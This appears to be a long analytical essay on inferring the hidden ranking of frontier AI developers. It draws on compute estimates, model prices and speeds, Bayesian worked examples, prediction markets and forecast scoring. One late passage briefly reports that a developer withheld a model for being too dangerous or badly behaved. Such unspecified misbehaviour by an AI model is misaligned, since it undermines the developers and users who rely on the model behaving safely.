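For Anthropic, Epoch relied mainly on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity. That is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Cheaper chips, rapid growth late in the year or an error in OpenAI's estimate could explain the difference. Google's figure involves the most guesswork. Epoch thinks Google had about 3.4 million H100e running and that DeepMind used between a third and two-thirds of them.

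This order doesn't match the public ranking. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were almost level on the ECI and Google was about 5 points behind, although Google DeepMind had probably started the year with more computing power than Anthropic. Moonshot's best model scored as high as Google's, but Moonshot is not among the five developers that Epoch believes have the most computing power.

Part of the mismatch arises because developers use different shares of their computing power to serve customers. OpenAI used about half of its computing power to serve around a billion users, which left some 870,000 H100e for research and training. Anthropic spent most of its computing budget on research and training. If the share was 60%, it had about 710,000 H100e for that work, or four-fifths of OpenAI's amount, although its total computing power was only two-thirds of OpenAI's.

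According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, and its spending is rising fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. OpenAI had committed to about $50 billion for the whole of 2026. If its spending rose steadily, its rate in the third quarter was about $55 billion a year.

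### Anthropic's 10^26 statement

On December 4, 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that people overestimate how much computing power it takes to train Claude. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10^26 FLOP each, and some took considerably less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish attributes many of the recent gains to better algorithms. The 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

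The fleet of chips that Epoch estimates Anthropic had at the end of 2025 could do 10^26 8-bit operations in about 30 hours at 40% of its advertised speed. Even an exact chip count would therefore be little help in estimating the size of any one model. The hard part is estimating what share of the company's computing power was used to train that model, and Anthropic has only recently begun to publish how it divides its computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*.

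Outsiders had guessed higher. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN, had put the initial training of Anthropic's Opus 4 series at 3 × 10^26 FLOP. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* suggests 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for a model that was "probably Mythos 5". In March 2025, Willison (2025) passed on a writer's correction of a similar mistake. Anthropic had told the writer that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not count as a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though later models would be much bigger.

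Some of the error may come from the number precision assumed for training. Nesov now guesses that Anthropic trained Opus 4 models with 16-bit numbers instead of 8-bit ones. An H100 does only half as many 16-bit operations a second, so a fourfold cut in estimated FLOP requires only a twofold cut in estimated hardware. Nesov's estimate fell from about 50,000 H100s to 25,000.

The statement could also be true if Anthropic's best models were much larger than the rest. The company released at least four Mythos or Fable models in 2026 and at least seven from its smaller lines, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. "Most" would still be accurate even if every Mythos and Fable model had exceeded 10^26 FLOP. Nesov thinks some did, so the estimate for Mythos 5 may be right.

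Estimates of training compute also depend on what is counted. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* says that pretraining used to account for 90–99% of training compute, but that developers now also rely on distillation and on training data written by other models. Regulators' totals often omit the compute used for these methods. If Anthropic trained a small Claude on the answers of a large one, the small model's total might not include the compute used to make the large one.

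The correction doesn't affect a ranking based on released models, because outsiders already have their scores. It does affect how efficient outsiders should think a developer's methods are. If an Opus model reached its known score with a third of the compute they had assumed, Anthropic's methods are three times as efficient as they had thought, and a large training run with those methods could produce a stronger internal model than they had expected. The same would apply to OpenAI and Google if outsiders have overestimated their training compute too, and then the order of the developers might not change.

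McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, but acknowledges that it can't see their data. The disclosure should be taken seriously because it gives competitors useful information. But it also makes Anthropic look good, and the company had gone public two weeks earlier.

### Prices, speeds and model families

A larger model costs more to run, so its price gives a rough idea of its size. Mythos costs about five times as much, which Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, takes as a sign that it is about five times as large. But companies don't set prices by size alone. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that GPT-4.5 was about five times the size of GPT-4o, although its output cost about 15 times as much. Large models are hard to spread across many chips, and OpenAI may have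 raised the price to discourage use.

That error grows when an outsider uses the estimated size to estimate training compute. Developers usually increase training data roughly in proportion to model size, so a model five times as large takes about 25 times as much compute, and one 15 times as large takes about 225 times as much. Inferring GPT-4.5's size directly from its price would therefore have overstated its training compute by a factor of nine.

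One can learn more about a model's design from its speed. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported how long four models took to begin answering as their input got longer. The delay grew with the square of the length for two versions of GPT-5.6, but almost in proportion to the length for Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5. Quadratic growth would be expected if a model compares every token with every earlier one. Anthropic has probably found a method that needs less computation for long texts. This helps in estimating its efficiency, but the test doesn't show whose model gives better answers.

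Outsiders can also work out which models were built on the same base model. AI Futures Project grouped OpenAI's models by price and by knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends. Two models with different cutoffs almost certainly come from different pretraining runs. AI Futures Project concluded that o1 was GPT-4o with extra reasoning training. OpenAI's later figures support this, since they show the same pretraining loss for both models.

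The o3 case was harder. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 with very high scores, then released a model called o3 in April 2025 with noticeably different scores. The group's best guess was that the first model was developed from GPT-4o and used about 100 times as much computing per task on the ARC-AGI puzzles, which made it too expensive to sell, and that the second was developed from the newer and cheaper GPT-4.1. Treating the two as one model would have made a change of product look like a decline in ability.

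A family tree of models can also point to an unreleased one. In 2025 OpenAI was selling GPT-4.5 without a reasoning version, so the group inferred that a reasoning version was the leading candidate for GPT-5 and guessed that OpenAI would spend about $2 billion, or 10^27 FLOP, on it. Outsiders can make the first inference from public facts, but the compute figure is a forecast of OpenAI's spending.

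### Staff, spending and rankings by inputs

Epoch AI archives job postings at Anthropic and OpenAI daily. Months before a company has any results to present, a run of new postings in one field can show where it plans to expand. But outsiders can't tell from the postings whether the company filled the jobs, and the most sought-after researchers rarely answer advertisements.

Research budgets are a broader measure. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, including about $8 billion on computing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported $16.8 billion for a category that consists mostly of shared AI research. Google makes many of its own chips and doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit margin, so DeepMind may well have had more computing power for research than OpenAI, despite a smaller budget.

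FutureSearch's *Top Frontier AI Labs and Models in 2026*, from early that year, ranks five developers on data, computing power, talent, automation of their own research and model quality, then averages the five ranks. Google came first. The table also shows the results when Epoch's later estimates for December 2025 replace FutureSearch's ranks for computing power.

| Developer | Computing rank, FutureSearch | Computing rank, Epoch AI | Average rank, FutureSearch | Average with Epoch's computing rank |
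|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Anthropic | 5 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| OpenAI | 4 | 1 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Meta | 3 | 4 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| xAI (now SpaceXAI) | 2 | 5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |

If Epoch's figures replace FutureSearch's, Google's lead disappears and the top three developers tie. FutureSearch seems to have given more credit for owning chips, while Epoch counts the chips a developer uses, including rented ones. FutureSearch also considered chips that companies had not yet installed. Meta and xAI rank at the bottom with either set of figures.

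FutureSearch set aside its own average and predicted that Anthropic would lead at the end of 2026. It placed Anthropic last for both data and computing power, but gave more weight to talent and to AI that speeds up research. As of December, Anthropic has one of the two best released models, so this prediction has held up better than the average. But a ranking that depends on how much weight to give talent mostly reflects the forecaster's opinion of the companies.

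### Secret efficiency and what inputs can still rule out

The main objection to this method is that developers keep their efficiency secret, and it may differ most between the developers an outsider wants to tell apart. By Epoch's central estimates, OpenAI had about 1.5 times Anthropic's computing power, but Anthropic would more than make up the difference if it were twice as efficient.

Differences of that size are quite possible. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares three older families of models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense. Gopher, from 2021, matched the scores of the other two, both from 2023, with about a tenth of the compute. The paper describing Gopher contains no obvious explanation.

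Better data may let a developer get more capability from the same computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using each year's best public methods and best public data from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they multiplied efficiency by about 1.9 each year. If secret methods improve at a similar speed, a developer four months ahead of a rival would be only about 1.2 times as efficient, and a threefold advantage would require a lead of almost two years.

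But those experiments used at most 10^19 FLOP, ten million times less than 10^26. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs but much more in large ones. In an invented example, one technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. An outsider therefore can't measure a method's benefit on a small model and assume it will be the same on Anthropic's largest.

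Outsiders can estimate efficiency by comparing released models' scores with their compute, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses public scores to estimate how fast efficiency improves across the field. For a single developer, such an estimate adds little to the public ranking and leaves out whatever the company has discovered since its last release.

Computing power, staff and money arguably still limit who can be near the front, even if they can't be used to rank the leaders. Given McCandlish's statement, the cost of one training run is a weaker limit than it used to be. At $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 FLOP costs roughly $70 million with 8-bit numbers and $140 million with 16-bit ones, which many companies could afford. A start-up with a hundredth of Anthropic's 2025 chip fleet could finish an 8-bit run of that size in about four months, but it would have no chips left for experiments.

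Epoch found that most of OpenAI's 2024 spending on research computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. According to 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the front without ever exceeding 10^26 FLOP in one run, but still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because developers need it for experiments, generating data and reinforcement learning. A small company can copy published methods or train on a leader's answers, which may be enough to follow closely, as Moonshot does. But to be secretly ahead, it would have to discover better methods than the leaders while running only a small fraction as many experiments.

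The limit is loosest for Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the five largest developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, partly because Google and Meta kept much of theirs for other purposes. Google could roughly double DeepMind's share without buying more chips, but it would have to take computing power from its other products and from paying customers, including Anthropic.

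## Turning the evidence into a ranking with probabilities

Scores, release delays, proofs and computing budgets can each suggest a different leader, so an outsider needs a way to weigh them together. The calculation below does this for the two invented developers, Alder and Birch, and gives a probability that Alder is ahead. Anyone who disagrees with an input can replace it and see how much the probability changes.

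### Starting from the released models

Alder's best released model scores 160 and Birch's scores 157, each with a standard error of 2 points. That error is realistic because it gives a 90% interval of about ±3.3 points, close to the intervals Epoch AI calculated for the top models in September.

If the two errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Alder's 3-point lead is 1.06 standard errors, and 86% of a bell curve lies below that point, so there is an 86% chance that Alder has the better released model.

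The errors in the two scores are probably not independent, because both models took many of the same benchmarks. If an error in a benchmark's estimated difficulty raises both scores, it cancels out of the comparison. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, Alder's chance rises to 93%. The bell curve is also a simplification. In a summer version of the ECI, Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 a score of 161.0 and a range of 158.2 to 169.2, which extends much further above the score than below it.

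### Adding the unreleased models

Next, the outsider has to guess each developer's internal lead. Suppose past releases suggest a lead of about 2 months for Alder and 5 for Birch, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 2 months. Suppose also that both developers improve by 1.5 points a month and have just released a model.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Best released model | 160 | 157 |
| Points gained during the internal lead | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 5 × 1.5 = 7.5 |
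| Estimate for best model of any kind | 163 | 164.5 |
| Error from the public score | 2 | 2 |
| Error from the internal lead | 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 | 2 × 1.5 = 3 |
| Combined error | 3.0 | 3.6 |

Alder now trails by 1.5 points, and the error in that difference is √(3.0² + 3.6²), or about 4.7. The chance that Alder is ahead is the share of a bell curve below −1.5 / 4.7 = −0.32, which is about 37%.

Alder's chance fell from 86% to 37% because Birch's longer internal lead outweighs its lower public score. It would have fallen further, to about 30%, if the outsider had known that Alder's lead was exactly 2 months and Birch's was exactly 5.

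The bell curve for Alder's lead includes a 9% chance that the lead is below zero, which is impossible because a company can't release a model before building it. Removing these values raises Alder's average lead slightly and its chance of being ahead to about 40%. The calculation also treats the two leads as independent, although competition may shorten both at once. A correlation of 0.5 between them would lower Alder's chance to about 35%. Both corrections matter much less than the guess that Birch holds models back three months longer.

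### Adding a proof

Alder then announces that an unreleased model has proved a famous theorem. Suppose such an announcement had a 30% chance if Alder is ahead and a 10% chance if it is behind. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of those chances:

odds before = 0.37 / 0.63 = 0.6

odds after = 0.6 × 3 = 1.8

probability after = 1.8 / (1 + 1.8) = 64%

One proof has made Alder the favourite, but the ratio of 3 is a judgement, and the answer depends heavily on it. A ratio of 2 would give 55%, and 5 would give 75%. A sensible way to choose the ratio is to ask how often a second-place company would have been able and willing to announce the same thing.

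The outsider must also avoid counting the proof twice. If they had already heard about it when they guessed Alder's internal lead, they may have guessed 2 months instead of 1 because of it. Multiplying by 3 as well would then count it again.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the model proves three theorems, each with a ratio of 3. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 27 and gives Alder a 94% chance. But the same model proved all three, so the proofs may not be independent. If any model strong enough to prove one of these theorems could prove the others, the extra two add no evidence and Alder's chance stays at 64%. Something in between is more plausible. If the second proof has a ratio of 1.5 once the first is known, and the third has a ratio of 1.2 once the first two are known, Alder's chance is 76%.

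Counting related results as independent favours whichever developer publishes the most. OpenAI's October release contained 372 families of results from one model. A reader who gave each family a likelihood ratio of only 1.05 and multiplied them all would conclude that the odds of OpenAI being ahead had risen by a factor of more than 70 million. A reader could make the same mistake with a leak, a staff interview and a benchmark score that all concern the same internal model.

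An error in the rate of progress can shift the ranking in either direction. The rate affects both developers' estimates, but it is multiplied by more months for Birch, so too high a rate favors Birch and too low a rate favors the other developer.

| Points gained per month, both developers | Alder's chance before the proof | After the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1.2 | 44% | 70% |
| 1.5 | 37% | 64% |
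| 2.0 | 30% | 56% |

Overestimating the rate makes the developer with the longer internal lead look too strong. Every comparison in the ranking uses the same rate, so an error in it distorts them all, and ten comparisons that agree may all be wrong for the same reason.

A rate of 1.5 points a month fits some recent history. In Epoch AI's summer data, OpenAI's best score rose from 154.7 in December 2025 to 161.3 in April 2026, or 1.5 points a month. Anthropic gained about 1.8 a month between Claude Opus 4.5 in November and Fable 5 in June. Google gained about 0.5 a month between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but those models came out three months apart, and a different pair might give a very different rate. If Birch improves at Anthropic's rate and Alder at OpenAI's, Alder's chance before the proof is 28% instead of 37%.

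The proof may also come from a specialised model, which a developer that is behind in general could still have built. The 10% chance of such a developer producing the proof should then be higher. At 20%, the ratio falls to 1.5 and Alder's chance to 47%. The invented developers may well be such a case. In the first table of their scores, Alder led in mathematics but Birch had the better model overall, so an outsider who raised Alder's chance from 37% to 64% because of the proof moved in the wrong direction.

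Selective disclosure weakens the proof as evidence in a similar way. Suppose Alder's model has a 3% chance of solving any one hard problem if Alder is ahead and a 1% chance if it is behind. If Alder chose one problem in advance and solved it, the ratio of those chances is 3. If it tried 20 and announced that it had solved at least one, the chance of that result is 46% if Alder is ahead and 18% if it is behind. The ratio is then 2.5, and Alder's chance of being ahead is 60%. With 200 attempts, the chances of at least one success are almost 100% and 87%, so the announcement puts Alder's chance of being ahead at 41%, barely above where it started. Reporting the number of successes out of 200 would restore most of the information, because Alder should solve about six problems if it is ahead and about two if it is behind.

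### Reporting ranks instead of a list

With more than two developers, a single ordered list hides most of the uncertainty. A third invented developer, Cedar, has a best released model that scores 155 with an error of 2, and an internal lead of 2 months with a standard deviation of 1.5 months. Its best model, released or not, should score about 158, with a combined error of 3.0. Before Alder's proof, the chances of each rank are as follows (rounding affects some totals).

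| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch | 61% | 32% | 7% |
| Alder | 36% | 53% | 11% |
| Cedar | 3% | 14% | 83% |

The most likely order is Birch, Alder, Cedar, but it has only a 52% chance of being entirely right. If the proof is three times as likely when Alder is first as when Alder is not, the chances of first place become 63% for Alder, 35% for Birch and 2% for Cedar.

A cautious outsider might rank one developer above another only when the probability that it is ahead is at least 90%. Birch is ahead of Cedar with 92% probability, which meets the threshold. Alder is ahead of Cedar with 88% probability, which falls just short, and neither Alder nor Birch reaches 90% against the other. The result is a partial order in which Birch is above Cedar and Alder is not ranked against either.

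Tiers are easier to read but can't always represent a partial order. Putting Alder and Birch in a top tier implies that Alder is above Cedar, while putting Alder with Cedar implies that Birch is above Alder. At a threshold of 85%, Alder and Birch do form a clean top tier. Anyone who publishes tiers should therefore state the threshold, and preferably the probabilities too.

Arena handles ties with a "rank spread". A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. Two models count as tied if their rank spreads overlap.

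IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives Arena's text scores for November 9–15. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 1526 (±10), Meta's Muse Wonder scored 1511 (±6), and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1507 (±6). Among these three alone, Google's rank spread is 1–2, Meta's is 1–3, and Anthropic's is 2–3. Google's interval lies entirely above Anthropic's, but both rank spreads include 2, so the two would be tied under the rule.

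Checking whether intervals overlap is a cautious way to test whether one developer is ahead of another. If Arena's margins are 95% intervals, Google leads Meta by about 2.5 standard errors and has about a 99% chance of truly being ahead, even though their intervals overlap by a point. Meta has about an 82% chance of being ahead of Anthropic. These probabilities are more useful than three overlapping intervals because they show that first place is fairly firm and second place is doubtful.

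### Separate rankings by field

The same week's results from Arena put the developers in a different order for each kind of work.

| Arena ranking | First developer | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text conversations | Google | Meta | Anthropic |
| Building web pages | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
| Agent tasks | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |

OpenAI had no model in the top ten for text, but it had one of the two best models on the ECI that month. Averaging the three rows would give an order that matches none of them.

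A hidden ranking also needs to be split by field, because the same evidence can have a different likelihood ratio in each. Alder's proof might be ten times as likely if Alder leads in mathematics as if it doesn't, but only 1.2 times as likely if it leads in legal work. If Alder's chance of leading starts at 37% in both fields, the proof raises it to 86% in mathematics and 42% in law.

A ranking should also state which models are eligible. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Google's model at the top of its Intelligence Index on October 28. Carbon was then restricted to selected users, so its first place did not belong in the public ranking as defined here. It also scored 59 to Claude Opus 5.5's 62 on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents.

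### What prediction markets measure

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that usually pay $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of roughly 70%. Polymarket and Kalshi, the best-known markets on AI, both offer contracts on which company or model is "best".

As of November 24, 2026, Polymarket prices implied a 97.25% probability that Google would have the best model at the end of the month and a 1.45% probability that Anthropic would, according to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November’s best AI model* (2026). The article lists Carbon as the favourite in Kalshi's December contract but gives no December prices for Kalshi or Polymarket.

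The contracts define "best" narrowly. For December, both sites use Arena's text ranking without style control (a correction for features, such as length and formatting, that can win votes), but their other rules differ.

| December 2026 contract | Kalshi | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| What the trader picks | A named model | A company |
| Time of the check on December 31 (New York time) | 10 a.m. | Noon |
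| Main criterion | Best possible rank, given the error margins | Rank |
| Tie-breakers, in order | Score, number of votes, earlier release | Score, alphabetical order of companies |

A trader can be right about the company and still lose on Kalshi, because each contract is on a specific model. In July, September and October 2026, none of the listed models came first, so every contract paid nothing. Adding up the prices of the listed Claude models doesn't give Anthropic's probability of coming first, because an unlisted Claude model might win.

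The hidden ranking does not affect the settlement. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* limits the leaderboard to publicly available models, except for early listings of models about to launch. A model also needs at least 1,000 votes, and typically more.

Polymarket's September contract paid out on Anthropic even though Google almost certainly had the model that voters would prefer. *Gemini 4 系列包揽 Arena 文本榜前三* (杨, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 took first place in Arena's text ranking on September 27 and that Google's Gemini 4 Argon overtook it four days later. Google launched Argon, which scored 16 points higher, about a day after the contract settled, so it must already have had the model by then.

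On October 13, Polymarket traders gave Google a 70% chance of having October's best model, Anthropic 23%, and OpenAI less than 1% (吳, 2026, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場*). OpenAI's unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem the month before, and OpenAI released its Yang–Mills proof two weeks later. Even a trader convinced that OpenAI had the world's best model would have had no reason to buy its contract unless they expected the model to be released and to win on Arena by October 31.

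Market results can also differ from other public rankings. Google or Anthropic won every monthly Polymarket contract from August 2025 to October 2026, but OpenAI led the ECI at the end of nine of the ten months from August 2025 to May 2026.

An unreleased model affects a price only through the chance that it will come out in time. Suppose a contract pays if Alder has the best released model on a given date. There is a 20% chance that both developers will release their best internal models before then, and otherwise nothing changes. Ignoring the proof, the contract should cost

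0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 37 = 76 cents

The price is 76 cents although Alder's chance of leading the hidden ranking is 37%. Someone who knew the 86% and the 20% chance of release could calculate the 37% from the price, but a one-cent error in the price would change the result by 5 percentage points, or by 20 points if the chance of release were 5%. Real traders' prices are far too noisy for this calculation.

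Insiders could make the market prices more accurate, but the rules forbid them from trading on what they know. Solflare's *Best AI at the end of 2026?* reproduces the terms of a year-end contract on the same ranking, and those terms exclude anyone holding material non-public information. Drew's *When Will We Reach AGI* describes companies scrambling to stop employees from betting on confidential information. Even an insider who broke the rules would profit mainly from knowing release dates, since a better model doesn't affect the payout if it stays unreleased.

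### Forecasts outside the markets

Forecasters can ask questions that markets don't, but they often choose the same public leaderboards because the answers are easy to check. In August 2026, Kalshi's price for Anthropic to lead the LiveBench coding benchmark at the end of the year was almost 60 cents. 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026) reports that a panel of eight put Anthropic's chance at only 35.0% and OpenAI's at 36.7%. Seven of them thought the biggest uncertainty was that OpenAI had not yet released a GPT-5.6 version of Codex, its line of programming models. The panel considered this unreleased model only as a possible entry on the leaderboard by December 31.

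State of AI Report's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?* similarly counts a Chinese developer as having taken the lead if its model reaches first place on a major leaderboard such as Arena's. A Chinese company could have the world's best model internally without meeting this condition, or could meet it by releasing sooner than American rivals with better internal models.

FutureSearch gives OpenAI about a 9% chance of releasing a "step-change" model by the end of 2026, meaning roughly one that leads broadly and keeps its lead for some time. It also mentions an internal OpenAI model, in training since August 28, that OpenAI has described as much stronger than its earlier ones. FutureSearch did not estimate the chance that OpenAI already leads in private, which could be high even if a step-change release is unlikely.

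### Scoring old guesses

Estimates of the hidden ranking can improve only if somebody checks them. Each estimate needs a date, a developer, a measure and a range, and the forecaster must not change it afterwards. For example, "On March 1, OpenAI's best model of any kind would have scored between 158 and 164 on the ECI" could be proved wrong, but "OpenAI is secretly far ahead" is too vague to test.

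The Brier score is a common way to grade probabilities. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. Birch was ahead in the invented example, so the outsider's first estimate of 37% for Alder scores 0.14, and the estimate of 64% after the proof scores 0.41. One bad score doesn't show that the reasoning was wrong, because events with a 36% chance happen often.

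Past market prices are easy to grade this way. In December 2025, Polymarket gave Google a 74% chance of having the best model at the end of March 2026 and a 65% chance at the end of June, according to The Deep View's *Prediction markets*. Anthropic won both months, so those prices score 0.55 and 0.42. Google won in October, so its 70% scores 0.09. The average of 0.35 is worse than always answering 50%, but three prices are far too few to judge a market. The two misses are also not independent, since Anthropic won every month from February to September.

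A forecasting record is harder to interpret when the forecasts have no probabilities. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own forecasts, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. A 48% rate of full hits would be poor for someone who was 90% sure of each forecast and very good for someone who gave each a 20% chance.

### A worked case: Anthropic in February 2026

A good date for testing the method is February 24, 2026, when Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Outsiders did not yet know about the model. Anthropic's best released model was Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on February 5 and scored 155.6 in Epoch AI's summer data.

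Suppose an outsider had used Redwood Research's figure of 2.5 months for the internal lead and the long-run trend of about 1.2 points a month. Opus 4.6 was 19 days old, so Anthropic would have had about 3.1 months of progress beyond it:

155.6 + 1.2 × 3.1 = 159.3

With an error of 2 points in the score and 1.5 months in the lead, the 90% range runs from about 155 to 164.

Fable 5, the first public model of the Mythos class, scored 161.0 in the same data. The estimate was at most about 2 points too low, and probably closer than that, because Anthropic had until June to improve on the February version. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a reconstruction by someone who knows the answer, and a real test would need an estimate written down in February.

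The same record doesn't show who was ahead that day. OpenAI's best released model scored 155.9, so the method would have given about even odds. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 157.9, nine days later and GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 161.3, on April 23, but a release rarely shows how good a model was two months earlier. If OpenAI already had something close to GPT-5.5 Pro in February, the companies were roughly level; otherwise, Anthropic was probably ahead.

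Some dated guesses are hard to grade. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up in research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times. Its author left the post unrevised after the announcement and linked to updated views separately, as a good record requires. But neither company has published a matching measurement. METR's autumn estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast doesn't match either, because it covers overall capability in different months.

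The AI Futures Project's guess of about 10^27 FLOP for GPT-5 is easier to check, and it did badly. Epoch AI later estimated 6.6 × 10^25, about 15 times less. Both figures are outside estimates, and Epoch calls its own speculative, but Epoch's figure would have to be very far off for the guess to be close.

### The models nobody gets to check

Guesses about models that are never released usually go unchecked, and those models are not a random sample. Developers hold some back because they are too dangerous or badly behaved, as OpenAI did with its next Astra model in September, and others because they perform worse than expected. 商傳媒 reports that Google DeepMind delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro because it had trouble reaching internal performance targets.

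Withholding either strong models or failures makes forecasters look more accurate than they are, because the missing cases are ones where outsiders guessed wrong. If developers mostly withhold their strongest models, the missing guesses were too low and the remaining record makes internal leads look shorter than they are, so the next estimate should be raised. The next estimate should be lowered if developers mostly withhold failures, because those missing guesses were too high.

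Slow releases cause a related bias. Suppose three of a developer's last four internal leads ended after 1, 1 and 3 months, and the fourth has lasted 6 months so far. The finished leads average 1.7 months. Including the fourth at its current length raises the average to 2.75 months, which is still too low because that model remains unreleased. An outsider should record the fourth lead as "at least 6 months" instead of waiting for it to end.

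When a developer publishes scores for its internal models, as Anthropic has, outsiders can check some of their guesses without waiting for a release. Google has published nothing comparable, so guesses about its internal models go unchecked for longer and should have wider ranges than guesses about Anthropic's.
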